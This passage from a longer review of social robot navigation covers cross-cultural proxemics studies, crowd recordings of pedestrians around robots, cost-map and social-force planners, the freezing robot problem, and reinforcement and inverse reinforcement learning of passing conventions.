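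Drivers also demonstrate more than distance. A driver who stops at the right distance but between two people in conversation would still teach the robot to interrupt. *F-Formations for Social Interaction in Simulation Using Virtual Agents* used a simulated hall with one virtual person alone at a table, pairs talking face to face and pairs standing side by side. The study examined whether drivers who joined these groups would respect the formation, and whether they would prefer the robot to find its own place.

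### Do distances between people apply to robots?

*My Telepresence, My Culture?* starts from the view that people's cultural preferences are similar for approaching robots and approaching people. The Argentinian and Chinese ratings don't fit Hall's predictions, so that view is at best partly right. A more basic question is whether people keep the same distance from a robot as from a person.

*How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, in this case from 27 studies. The person's gender, the robot's general type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached all had small or inconsistent effects on distance. The underlying data were uneven. The original experiments had used many different methods, and Leichtmann and Nitsch had to estimate some values from published graphs and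 get others by email.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results. According to *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* (2024), people prefer to keep about 1 m from another person but only 50–100 cm from a humanoid robot 121 cm tall. But in *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots* (Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues, 2023), people who watched first-person videos of a human or a robot approaching were more comfortable with the human. The 121 cm robot's height may explain part of the conflict, since people look down at a robot that short. *SensHRPS* (2025), an eye-tracking study of comfort near robots, summarises earlier work as showing that people often give taller and more humanlike robots more space.

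Some patterns from human encounters seem to disappear with robots. In *Give me space* (2023), people were more comfortable with women than with men, but whether a robot looked female or male made no significant difference. Participants also rated humans as more attractive than humanoid robots, and more able to act and feel. If people feel at ease with others partly because they attribute a mind to them, distances measured between humans will be less reliable for designing robots that don't look as if they have one.

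Studies also disagree about the angle of approach. Participants in *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* wanted more distance when the robot came from the front than from behind, and it didn't matter whether they were sitting or standing. Viewers in Hantula and colleagues' study preferred an approach from the side to one from the front. But *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) also cites an experiment in which people wanted the most distance behind them, where they can't see what is coming. Some planners use an egg-shaped zone with more room in front, which would be the wrong way round for those people.

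### Robots in real crowds

Nearly all these experiments took place in laboratories or on screens. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, instead used recordings of robots in public places. They measured how close each pedestrian came to the robot, edge to edge, and compared this with the gaps pedestrians left around each other. They excluded pairs who moved side by side to avoid counting friends walking together.

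People generally gave moving robots more room. The table shows the largest extra clearance in close passes for two of the places.

| Place and robot | Sparse crowd | Medium crowd | Dense crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lausanne: a mobility vehicle with a rider, up to 4.7 km/h | 10 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm |
| Austin: driverless robots on wheels or legs, mostly about 5.4 km/h | 23 cm | 13 cm | 5 cm |

At Stanford, where the robot mostly stood still, people gave it only slightly more room than they gave each other, and not consistently. In Austin's sparse crowds, people came within 30 cm of another pedestrian about ten times as often as they came that close to a robot. In dense crowds the ratio fell to 1.25, presumably because people had no room to move farther away.

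People made this extra room without turning or braking more sharply than they did around each other. In Lausanne, the average turning rate differed by less than about 2 degrees per second. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues conclude that pedestrians adjust early and slightly, which changes where they walk more than how abruptly they move.

In Lausanne, people also gave the robot more room when it moved faster, about 39 cm for each additional metre per second in sparse crowds and 20 cm in dense ones. At the sparse-crowd rate, a robot that sped up from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s would get an extra 31 cm or so, which is more than the difference between the Arab and German participants. Slowing the robot down might therefore make people more comfortable than adjusting it to each country would.

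That comparison may overstate the effect of speed, because robots and their riders tend to go faster where people are already farther away. Sorting the recordings by crowding removes some of this bias but not all. The pedestrians' own speed had a much weaker link with clearance, which supports the idea that people respond to the robot's speed in particular. Only an experiment that controls the robot's speed could establish how large the effect is.

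Pedestrians in Austin left more extra room than those in Lausanne. Differences between the robots may explain this, though a reader of Hall might attribute it to American habits. The Austin robots were faster, looked more industrial and carried nobody. The collection also included 15 minutes of recordings from Seoul, South Korea, but these contained too few close passes for a reliable comparison.

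### Few attempts at replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the Arab–German or the three-country experiment with a larger sample. Nahum and colleagues reviewed 39 experiments on distances between people and robots published from 2020 to 2025 and found that none treated culture as a variable. Three considered gender, one considered age and one considered previous experience with robots. Thirty took place in laboratories, and most varied only one factor at a time.

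Their review missed at least one relevant study. In *Investigating the Influence of Cultural Backgrounds on Proxemics to Telepresence Robots*, Prilla and Mouliom (2025) studied how culture affects the distance people keep from telepresence robots. Other recent comparisons address related questions. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares German and Japanese attitudes to a cleaning robot but doesn't measure distance. *Virtual proxemics "in the wild"* (2026) compares the distances that Japanese and Italian adults keep from virtual people, not robots.

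A better robot experiment could borrow features from both studies. The German–Japanese survey had 345 participants, with women making up about half of each group and similar numbers in each age band. The Japanese–Italian study used portable virtual-reality equipment at public fairs, which lets researchers show people other than students the same encounter in each country.

### Separating culture from age, gender and experience

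Lim and colleagues name low statistical power as one of the main weaknesses of research on culture and robots. Power is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. For a comparison of two countries with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 15.7 · (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation within a country and d is the difference to detect. In the Nao experiment, s was about 23 cm. Among Croatians in the 42-country survey it was about 29 cm.

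| Difference to detect | People per country if s = 23 cm | People per country if s = 29 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 21 | 33 |
| 10 cm | 83 | 132 |
| 5 cm | 332 | 528 |

With 12 people per group, Eresha and colleagues had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found. Justifying a country-specific setting that moves a robot by 10 cm would require data from about 100 people in each country.

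These numbers hold only if participants represent their whole country, which people from a single site may not. Suppose the average distance at a site typically differs from the national average by 10 cm. With one site per country, the measured difference between two countries could then be off by 28 cm in either direction, however many people took part. Detecting a 20 cm difference between the countries would take about seven sites in each, with 20 people per site. Detecting a 10 cm difference would take about 24 sites in each.

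Age and gender are easier to handle. Researchers can recruit equal numbers of men and women in the same age bands in each country, as the German–Japanese survey nearly did. Correcting for age statistically afterwards works less well when the groups' ages barely overlap. If nearly all the Americans are over 40 and nearly all the Chinese under 35, researchers have to guess how older Chinese people would have answered.

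Each participant should meet a human stranger as well as the robot, with both following the same path at the same speed. The experiment could then test whether the gap between countries is the same for robots as for people, which none of the three experiments did. This needs no more participants than the table gives if participants' distances from the robot and from the stranger correlate at 0.5 or more. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues used a similar approach in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* to study the effects of room size and mental load. Every participant experienced all six combinations, and the team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable subgroup later.

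Experience with robots is the hardest factor to separate from culture, because it may be part of how countries differ. If people in one country meet delivery robots every day, they may let robots come closer for that reason alone. A company choosing a distance setting for next month can include this effect, since its robots will meet people as they are now, but a researcher who wants to explain the difference between countries has to remove it. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stood closer to a robot they had met before, so one option is to measure everyone on arrival and again after several sessions with the robot. If the gap between countries narrows, unfamiliarity accounted for part of it, and a setting based on first encounters would soon be out of date.

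## Robots with hand-written social rules

The first designers of social navigation wrote the rules themselves, before most of these measurements were available. At Carnegie Mellon University, Rachel Kirby wrote rules for a planner called COMPANION (Constraint-Optimizing Method for Person-Acceptable Navigation). *COMPANION* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2009) describes the method and reports tests in simulation. *Social Robot Navigation* (Kirby, 2010) reports later tests on a real robot in a hallway.

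### COMPANION's constraints and weights

Kirby gave each social convention its own social cost. The planner's constraints include these:

| Constraint | What raises the cost |
|---|---|
| Minimise distance | A longer path |
| Personal space | Driving close to a person, especially in front of them |
| Tend to the right | Passing an oncoming person on the left |
| Overtake on the left | Overtaking a person on the right |
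| Face the direction of travel | Driving sideways or backwards |

An earlier planner from 2007 dealt only with people's comfort. In *Human-Aware Navigation using External Omnidirectional Cameras*, Mateus, Miraldo and colleagues (2015) credit Kirby with adding social rules, such as which side to overtake on, and habits of human walking, such as facing forwards.

The planner multiplies each cost by a weight, adds the results and looks for the path with the lowest total:

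total cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

If a designer doubles the weight on personal space, the robot will accept a detour twice as long to avoid the same intrusion. Kirby showed in simulation that changing the weights, or swapping in constraints for another culture's conventions, changes the robot's behaviour. A company could therefore adapt COMPANION to Japan, where people keep left, by mirroring the keep-right constraint and leaving everything else alone.

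### A hill around each person

COMPANION's personal-space cost is a bell-shaped hill centred on the person and longer in front than behind. If x is the robot's distance in front of the person (negative if it is behind) and y its distance to the side, the cost is

cost(x, y) = exp(−x² / 2σ² − y² / 2σₛ²)

The cost is 1 at the person's centre and falls with distance at a rate set by the widths σ and σₛ. The width σ is smaller behind the person than in front. In each of the four main directions, the cost is 0.61 at one width away and 0.14 at two. Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues (2020) give the full formula in *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation*, which also rotates the cost function to match the direction the person faces. They call the widths variances, but the formula squares them, so they are standard deviations in metres.

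The hill of cost around a person grows with walking speed. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld, 2021) uses a version from Kirby in which the front width in metres is twice the person's speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 0.5 m. The side width is two-thirds of the front width, and the rear width is half of it. For someone walking at 1.3 m/s, the widths are 2.6 m in front, 1.73 m to each side and 1.3 m behind. A robot 2 m in front of that person has a cost of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for a robot 2 m behind.

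Mateus and colleagues accepted this shape for walkers but gave people standing still a round hill, because with the first shape a robot might pass too close behind them. That choice fits the experiment in which people wanted the most distance behind them.

A hill can also make a robot pass a person on a particular side. To make a robot overtake on the left, Mateus and colleagues placed a second, narrow hill on the person's right, with a width of 1.5 m in that direction. The same hill would make an oncoming robot keep right, because both manoeuvres put the robot on the person's left. For a country where people keep left, a designer would move the hill to the person's left.

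### Changing the width in the corridor

In the 2 m corridor, the robot can drive down the middle and pass the walker 10 cm away, or move over and pass 70 cm away. The formula measures between the centres of the two bodies, which adds half a metre, so the distances become 0.6 m and 1.2 m. When the robot and the walker are side by side, x is zero and only the side width matters. With Kirby's width for a walker, the costs are

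middle: exp(−0.6² / (2 × 1.73²)) ≈ 0.94

moved over: exp(−1.2² / (2 × 1.73²)) ≈ 0.79

Suppose, as before, that the robot's own cost is 10 for driving down the middle and 11 for moving over, and that the weight on personal space is 4. The table compares Kirby's width for a walking person, the narrower width that Mateus and colleagues used for walkers, and Kirby's width for a person standing still. The lower total in each row is in bold.

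| Side width of the hill | Cost 10 cm away | Cost 70 cm away | Total, middle | Total, moved over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m (Kirby, standing) | 0.20 | 0.00 | **10.8** | 11.0 |
| 0.87 m (Mateus and colleagues, walking) | 0.79 | 0.38 | 13.1 | **12.5** |
| 1.73 m (Kirby, walking) | 0.94 | 0.79 | **13.8** | 14.1 |

The robot moves over for the middle width but stays in the centre for the other two. The narrow hill adds little penalty even for a close pass, while the wide one adds a high penalty everywhere in the corridor, so moving over reduces it too little to justify leaving the centre. At this weight, the robot makes room only if the side width is between about 0.36 and 1.29 m. Widening the hill for Romania, where people ask for the most distance, could therefore make the robot pass closer.

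A real planner adds up the cost along the whole path, so its thresholds would differ, but tuning it is also a problem. Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, tested altered cost maps with people in an office hallway 17 m long and about 1.5 m wide. The changes significantly affected the encounters, but Lu warns that designers must tune the maps carefully to get the effect they want.

### How people judged the robot

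In Kirby's user study, people passed a robot called Grace in a hallway. They interpreted its movements by human social norms and attributed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved. Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) report in *Look Further*, a study of a delivery robot in apartment hallways, that Kirby found significant effects on some of the participants' ratings.

This supports starting from human conventions, at least for passing in a hallway. It is weaker support for any particular parameter setting, because people can notice that one robot is more considerate than another even if the more considerate robot's width or weight setting isn't right.

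Later designers kept the hill and added rules. Ginés Clavero and colleagues stretched it sideways for someone cooking, who moves between the stove and the fridge, and enlarged it around someone in the bathroom to keep robots away. They also cut a "cooperation zone" out of the hill so that a robot could come close enough to help. In 100 simulated approaches to a person, personal-space intrusion fell from 40% to 8%, but the robot's average minimum distance from the person also fell, from 68 to 57 cm. The intrusion score presumably improved because the zone in front of the person no longer counted as personal space, so the improvement isn't evidence that anyone would have been more comfortable.

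In *Beyond the Plane*, Ribeiro and Macharet (2025) add height to Kirby's hill for drones and robot arms. They found no study that had measured discomfort at every height, so they estimated it from safety limits on how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. The head, which tolerates the least pressure, gets a discomfort of 1, while the hips get 0.46.

### The social force model

The hill assigns a cost to places, and a planner then searches for a route. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, had earlier described walking without any search. In their model, each simulated pedestrian accelerates towards a goal while other people, walls and obstacles push them away. The push from another person is

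f = −∇V(b), with V(b) = V₀ · exp(−b / σ)

V₀ sets the strength of the repulsion, and σ sets how fast it fades. ∇V is the slope of V, so the force points in the direction in which V falls fastest. For a person standing still, b is the distance to them. For a moving person, the lines of equal repulsion are ellipses that stretch about one step ahead of them. People behind a walker influence them less than people in front do.

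If σ is 0.3 m, the repulsive force from a standing person is 7.4 times as strong at 0.6 m as at 1.2 m. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* describes this non-physical repulsion as respect for other people's private spheres, and points out that the forces between two people need not be equal and opposite, unlike those in Newton's mechanics.

The model was written to simulate crowds, but roboticists also use it to steer robots. According to Shiba and colleagues, people in one experiment found a robot that avoided them this way more comfortable and less threatening than one without social behaviour. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) object that the strength and range of the forces can vary a lot between pedestrians, so designers often have to tune them individually, and that robots following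 such models can weave from side to side.

The repulsion also doesn't determine which side people pass on. If two simulated walkers approach each other exactly head-on, it pushes each straight back and neither moves aside. They need a small random disturbance or a separate rule to get past each other.

### The freezing robot problem

A designer might choose a strict minimum distance over a hill or a force because it is easy to state and check. In a crowd, though, this rule can leave the robot with nowhere to go.

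Suppose that people half a metre wide stand on an even grid, and that a robot of the same width must stay at least 0.46 m from everyone, the limit of Hall's intimate zone. To pass between two people, it needs a gap of 0.5 + (2 × 0.46) = 1.42 m, or 1.92 m between their centres, so it is stuck if there is more than one person per 3.7 m². With a minimum distance of 1.22 m, the limit of Hall's personal zone, it is stuck above one person per 12 m². *Frozone* (2020), a method for moving robots through crowds, is meant for up to about one person per square metre. At that density on the grid, the robot would touch the people on both sides. Real crowds are uneven, so some gaps are wider, but not necessarily where the robot needs them.

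Predicting where people will walk makes the problem worse. If a planner's uncertainty about a walker's position grows by 30 cm to each side for every second of the forecast, then after three seconds the area she might occupy is 2.3 m wide. The planner treats the whole 2 m corridor as blocked, although she will use only a small part of it, so the robot stops or moves back and forth. The roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem.

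Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction isn't enough to solve this problem. If five people walk abreast towards a robot with small gaps between them, a perfect forecast of their paths without the robot there contains no gap wide enough for it. In reality, two of them would move apart as it approached. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that a robot can't move well through dense crowds without a model of how it and the people nearby cooperate to avoid collisions.

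In the earlier notation, the predicted human paths τ̃ must depend on the robot's own path τ, so the planner minimises

c(τ) + λ · cˢ(τ, τ̃(τ))

Joint planning requires far more computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities grows as 2 to the power 2nT, where n is the number of agents and T the number of time steps. For five agents and ten steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. He proposes a method whose computation grows only as 2 to the power n, or 32 for five agents.

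The other difficulty is that people may not make room. Wang and colleagues point out that pedestrians can easily fail to notice a short robot, and *Frozone* tries to reduce freezing without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. In the Austin recordings, people left robots much less extra room in dense crowds than in sparse ones. A planner that relied on people moving half a metre aside would press into anyone who had no space to move. Designers therefore have to set another spacing norm, which is how much room the robot should expect people to make.

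### A network that keeps to one side

Chen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained simulated agents to expect cooperation from one another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. The agents were rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and penalized for colliding or coming too close. They all followed the same policy, so each learned to move among others that would also give way.

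The first version, CADRL, developed passing habits without being given any social rule. Two identical agents meeting head-on passed on the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left, which matches no human convention. The habits also depended on chance details of the training. Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty for breaking a social rule and called the result SA-CADRL, for "socially aware". They argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but easy to specify what not to do.

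The penalty has the form

R_norm = q · I(S)

where q is a negative number and I(S) is 1 if the other agent is in a forbidden region and 0 otherwise. The right-hand version has three regions:

| Manoeuvre | The robot loses reward if the other agent is |
|---|---|
| Passing | 1–4 m ahead, up to 2 m to the robot's right, and coming towards it |
| Overtaking | up to 3 m ahead, up to 1 m to the robot's left, slower, and going the same way |
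| Crossing | within 2 m and moving across towards the robot's right, with a further condition on their relative motion |

The robot loses reward when an oncoming person is on its right, so it learns to pass on the right, keeping the person on its left. The passing and crossing penalties apply only while the goal is more than 3 m away. For the left-hand version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the penalty regions and trained a second network from the same starting point. They also had to mirror some simulated paths during training, because otherwise a network could still take the wrong side after 2,000 rounds.

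The exact boundaries of the regions did not matter much. With regions 30% smaller, training took 1,250 rounds instead of 700, but the behaviour was about the same. Much larger regions could make training fail. In the corridor example, by contrast, the width of the hill decided which path the robot took. A clearance rule has to balance comfort against delay, whereas the penalty for the wrong side mostly decides between two equally quick paths, so it can be approximate.

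Chen and colleagues then ran 200 random encounters. The table gives the percentage of two-agent cases in which each method followed the right-hand rule.

| Method | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, a fixed avoidance rule | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| CADRL | 63 | 62 | 57 |
| SA-CADRL without the penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 |
| SA-CADRL, left-hand version | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| SA-CADRL, right-hand version | 98 | 85 | 83 |

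Without the penalty, the network usually passed on the right but also overtook on the right, a combination that people in neither kind of country would expect. With the penalty, the robot still broke the rule when following it would have meant a long detour. The right-hand version took an average of 0.31 seconds longer than a straight run to the goal, while CADRL took 0.25 seconds longer. In encounters between four agents, the right-hand version followed its rule less often, in 88% of passes and about 70% of crossings and overtakings. These scores measure how often the robot complied with the regions the team had written, not whether people liked the result.

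The team tested the right-hand version among real pedestrians by putting it on a wheeled vehicle and sending it to ten random goals in a busy campus building. The goals were on average more than 50 m apart, and the vehicle drove at up to about 1.2 m/s, normal walking speed. About ten people a minute came within 2 m of it, including tourists and students between lectures. A safety driver walked 5 m behind and never had to intervene.

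That is encouraging for a robot at walking speed, but the trial was short. Driving 500 m at 1.2 m/s takes about seven minutes, which would mean about 70 encounters. Even with no interventions in 70 encounters, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 4%. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask the pedestrians what they thought, and didn't test the left-hand version in the same building, which would have shown how much the side mattered.

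### Why the side must match the place

Game theorists call the choice of a side a coordination problem. Suppose that the robot and the walker each have to choose before seeing what the other does:

| | Walker keeps right | Walker keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps right** | They pass | They block each other |
| **Robot keeps left** | They block each other | They pass |

If 90% of walkers in a building keep right, a robot that keeps right will be blocked in 10% of head-on encounters, and one that keeps left will be blocked in 90%. A designer who chooses the wrong side therefore gets a robot that fails with nearly everyone, rather than one that performs slightly worse.

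A compromise doesn't work for choosing which side to pass on, because the midpoint between left and right is the middle of the corridor, where the robot would be in the walker's way. It works better for distance, since stopping halfway between the Arab and German participants' distances puts the robot only 10 cm off for either group.

Copying the local mixture of habits is also a mistake. If 70% of walkers keep right, a robot that always keeps right will pass smoothly 70% of the time. One that keeps right in a random 70% of encounters will do so only

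(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

or 58% of the time. The robot should always take the majority's side, even where the majority is small. To do that, its designer needs to know which side people at the site actually take, which only recordings can show.

In one respect, the problem is less serious than it appears in the table, because a walker who notices early that a robot is moving to the unexpected side can switch sides. A robot on the wrong side causes the most trouble when people cannot tell until late which side it will take.

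### Changing lanes early

Shiba and colleagues tested how much a robot improves a hallway encounter by choosing a side early. Their company, Woven by Toyota, built a delivery robot for the apartment buildings of Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji in Japan. The robot is 65 cm wide and 125 cm tall, and travels at only 0.4 m/s. It normally drives down the middle of the hallway. When it detects someone approaching 8 m away, it moves to the left, the customary side in Japan.

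Like COMPANION, the system uses a hand-written cost in the global planner. A map stores the direction of the lane for every 5 cm square of floor, and when a person appears the planner adds

c = 0.5 − 0.5 (**v** · **d**)

to each step, where **v** is the lane direction and **d** the robot's direction of travel. The cost is 0 for driving along the lane, 0.5 for driving across it and 1 for driving against it.

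The 8 m distance came from a pilot study with ten people in which an operator controlled the robot. At 2 and 4 m, the robot swerved so abruptly that it felt less safe. At 6 m, participants found it uncomfortably close, and at 10 m some found the manoeuvre confusing. Some were also uneasy about a robot that stayed at the side throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position.

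In the main study, 42 employees each walked through a mock-up hallway and met the robot under different settings. The team excluded one employee who deliberately provoked it. In three of the behaviours, the robot was already on the left and kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped when it came within 1.2 m of the person. All of them except stopping included short-range avoidance.

Participants rated each encounter on scales from 1 to 7. When they met the robot head-on, the early lane change scored 5.15 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. They rated it significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives, and significantly more polite than keeping a constant speed or slowing down. It wasn't significantly more polite than stopping, which people in an earlier web survey had also rated as the most polite behaviour. The lane change didn't get people to their destination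 any faster, although some felt that it did.

The timing helps explain the result. If the walker approaches at 1.3 m/s, the gap closes at 1.7 m/s. The robot has 4.7 seconds before they meet when the walker is 8 m away, but only 0.7 seconds at 1.2 m. In that time it could move at most 14 cm sideways, because its maximum sideways speed is 0.2 m/s.

However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of reacting early. The lane-changing robot also left the participant 20 cm more room by driving closer to the wall than the others, and it was the only one that visibly changed sides. Only the ten-person pilot compared different reaction distances. A fairer test would have the robot make the same lane change, to the same final position, at several distances. The participants worked for the company, and the team excluded anyone who had lived in Japan for less than a year, so nobody new to the local custom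 took part.

At blind corners, no behaviour did significantly better than the others. The walls hid people until they were close, so the robot couldn't use its long-range detection. Some participants also preferred a robot that carried on smoothly and let them walk around it, while others wanted it to stop, slow down or move aside to show that it had noticed them. In a straight hallway, an early lane change meets both preferences because it is gentle but still easy to see. Around a corner, the robot doesn't have time to move gently, and an abrupt movement startles people.

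Many participants barely noticed any difference at the corner. One said they understood it only after seeing a diagram of the task, though some passes had felt easier than others, much as Hall would have predicted for a tacit norm. Moving left may have made some corners worse, since the robot tended to cut the corner on left turns, but the ratings don't show whether it did. Shiba and colleagues suggest adding lights or sounds, which could alert someone to a robot before either can see the other.

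## Learning social costs from how people walk

Kirby set COMPANION's weights and widths by hand, and in the 2 m corridor a badly chosen width made the robot pass closer. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates such numbers from recordings of people. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues at the University of Freiburg in Germany tested the idea in detail in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

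### From recorded paths to weights

The method describes every recorded path by a few numbers called features. The Freiburg team used five for the shape of a path:

| Feature | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Seconds from start to goal |
| Acceleration | Acceleration squared, added up over the path |
| Speed | Speed squared, added up over the path |
| Closeness to people | 1 / distance² to each other person, added up over the path |
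| Closeness to obstacles | 1 / distance² to the nearest obstacle, added up over the path |

As in COMPANION, the cost of a path is a weighted sum, but here the recordings determine the weights. The team assumed that people usually take cheap paths and occasionally take expensive ones. The probability of a path x is

p(x) = exp(−θ · f(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the list of features, θ is the list of weights, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one path costs 1 unit more than another, people take it about 37% as often.

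The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would produce the same average features as the recordings. The principle is to choose the most spread-out of them, which assumes nothing about the walkers beyond those averages.

The program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the average features of the paths the formula predicts. It raises the weight on closeness if the predicted walkers come closer together than the real ones did, and lowers it if they stay farther apart. It changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the predicted and observed averages, and stops when the averages match.

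Suppose that 80% of recorded walkers in the 2 m corridor move over and 20% stay in the middle. Staying in the middle takes 10 seconds and has a closeness of 4, while moving over takes 11 seconds and has a closeness of 1. The recorded average closeness is therefore 1.6. With the weight on time fixed at 1, the search for the other weight goes like this:

| Weight on closeness | Cost, middle | Cost, moved over | Predicted share moving over | Predicted average closeness |
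|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 27% | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 62% | 2.13 |
| 0.8 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 80% | 1.59 |

The prediction fits at 0.8, so these walkers behave as if one unit of closeness were as bad as 0.8 seconds of delay. In the earlier cost formula, this number was λ, which the designer had to make up.

Real walkers have infinitely many possible paths, so the program estimates the predicted averages from random samples. Each sample contains the paths of everyone in the encounter together, which lets the model include how people make room for each other.

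Small adjustments to a path can't turn a pass on the left into a pass on the right without going through the other person. So the team treated each combination of passing sides as a separate class and learned a second set of weights for choosing between classes. One feature measures which way the line between two people turns as they pass, so recordings from a place where people keep left would produce a weight that favours the left. Another feature counts how often someone walks through the middle of a group.

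The Freiburg robot drives the most likely path in the most likely class, so it always passes on the side most people choose. The team chose this mainly because sampling paths in the learned proportions was too slow to do while driving.

### Predicting how people walk

The team learned weights from two sets of recordings. In the first, four people spent an hour in a test area of about 11 by 8 m, reading and memorising newspaper articles posted at numbered places. At a signal, each walked to their next article while avoiding the others, which produced 81 encounters. The second set, by Pellegrini and colleagues, covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and contained 71 encounters of three to five people.

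The researchers repeatedly trained the model on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. It predicted people's positions more accurately than the social force model, a collision-avoidance rule called reciprocal velocity obstacles, and the team's own earlier method from Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (2012). The team also fitted the social force model and reciprocal velocity obstacles to the recordings, and the published settings for those two methods did no better than the fitted ones. The new model's advantage therefore came from its form as well as from having data. All the methods were given each person's destination, which a robot in a real corridor would not know.

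In a test of human-likeness, ten people each watched 40 animations of walkers and judged whether a human or a machine had produced each one.

| Source of the animation | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues' model | 68% |
| Kuderer and colleagues' model | 40% |
| Social force model | 35% |

Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the 11-point gap between the learned model and real people could be due to chance. The gap between the learned model and the other two models is much too large for chance to explain. But the viewers judged whether movement looked human, and people can stand too close, so these ratings don't show whether the model keeps an appropriate distance.

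### Driving a wheelchair

The team then put the learned model on a robotic wheelchair, which updated its plan five times a second. In one trial, the wheelchair met a pedestrian beside an obstacle in a corridor and predicted that he would pass on one side. When he kept to the other side, the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way. In another trial, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. The wheelchair kept going because it predicted that they would move apart, and they did.

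These were demonstrations, and the pedestrians gave no ratings. The numbers come from ten simulated encounters in which the learned model and a conventional planner, A*, each tried to get past two people. A* assumed the people would keep walking at a constant velocity, and the team tested it with two minimum distances.

| Planner | Closest distance | Average speed | Time blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
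| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, minimum 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, minimum 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The learned model kept almost as much distance as the cautious A* at twice the speed. However, the two simulated people were replaying movements made to avoid a third person, whom the planner replaced. They had already made room for someone who moved like a human, which favours a planner that also moves like one. The two methods also predict people's movements differently, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the learned weights.

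### What the designer still chooses

Even when a robot learns the weights, the designer still chooses the features. The Freiburg closeness feature depends only on distance, so it penalizes being a metre in front of someone as much as being a metre behind. However much data it was given, this model could not learn that personal space extends farther in front, as in Kirby's model, or farther behind, as it did for the people who wanted most room there.

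A neural network can replace the weighted sum. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo used one to learn a more flexible cost from a large open collection of pedestrian tracks. This removes the assumption that costs add up, but someone still has to choose the network's inputs. If they leave out which way people are facing, the network can't learn that it matters.

The designer also chooses whom to record. The Freiburg laboratory weights come from four people who knew they were in an experiment and were thinking about newspaper articles. The model gives everyone the same weights, so if one of the four liked more room than the others, the result is a compromise that may suit none of them. The model also learns how people behave around each other, but pedestrians in Lausanne and Austin gave moving robots more room than they gave each other.

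Kretzschmar and colleagues offer an alternative when a robot shouldn't behave like a pedestrian. Someone drives the robot by remote control in the building where it will work, and the program learns its weights from that driving. A care home could teach its robot to keep more distance than the staff do, if the driver knows what distance the residents want.

### One distance, two explanations

In the two-path example, the weight on time was fixed at 1. The model also predicts that 80% of walkers move over if the weight on time is 2 and the weight on closeness is 1.13. To distinguish between these two pairs of weights, the recordings must include a third option, such as a wide detour that takes 13 seconds and avoids closeness entirely. The model predicts that 19% of walkers would take the detour under the first pair of weights and 4% under the second.

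More options within one corridor don't always help. Suppose a corridor is 1.9 m wide, people are half a metre wide, and they won't walk closer than 15 cm to a wall. The widest gap two people can leave between them as they pass is 60 cm, and the recordings show them leaving 60 cm. They may want only 60 cm, or they may want 120 cm and be getting as near to it as the walls allow. Both explanations predict the same recordings, so recording for longer won't show which is right.

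The difference appears when the walls move. For people who start out heading straight at each other, the two explanations predict these gaps:

| Corridor width | Widest possible gap | If people want 60 cm | If people want 120 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 30 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.9 m | 60 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| 2.2 m | 90 cm | 60 cm | 90 cm |
| 3.0 m | 170 cm | 60 cm | 120 cm |

A robot that drives only in the 1.9 m corridor can use either explanation, because both give the right behaviour there. But in a 3 m lobby, a robot using the wrong explanation would either leave people half the space they want or make an unnecessary detour.

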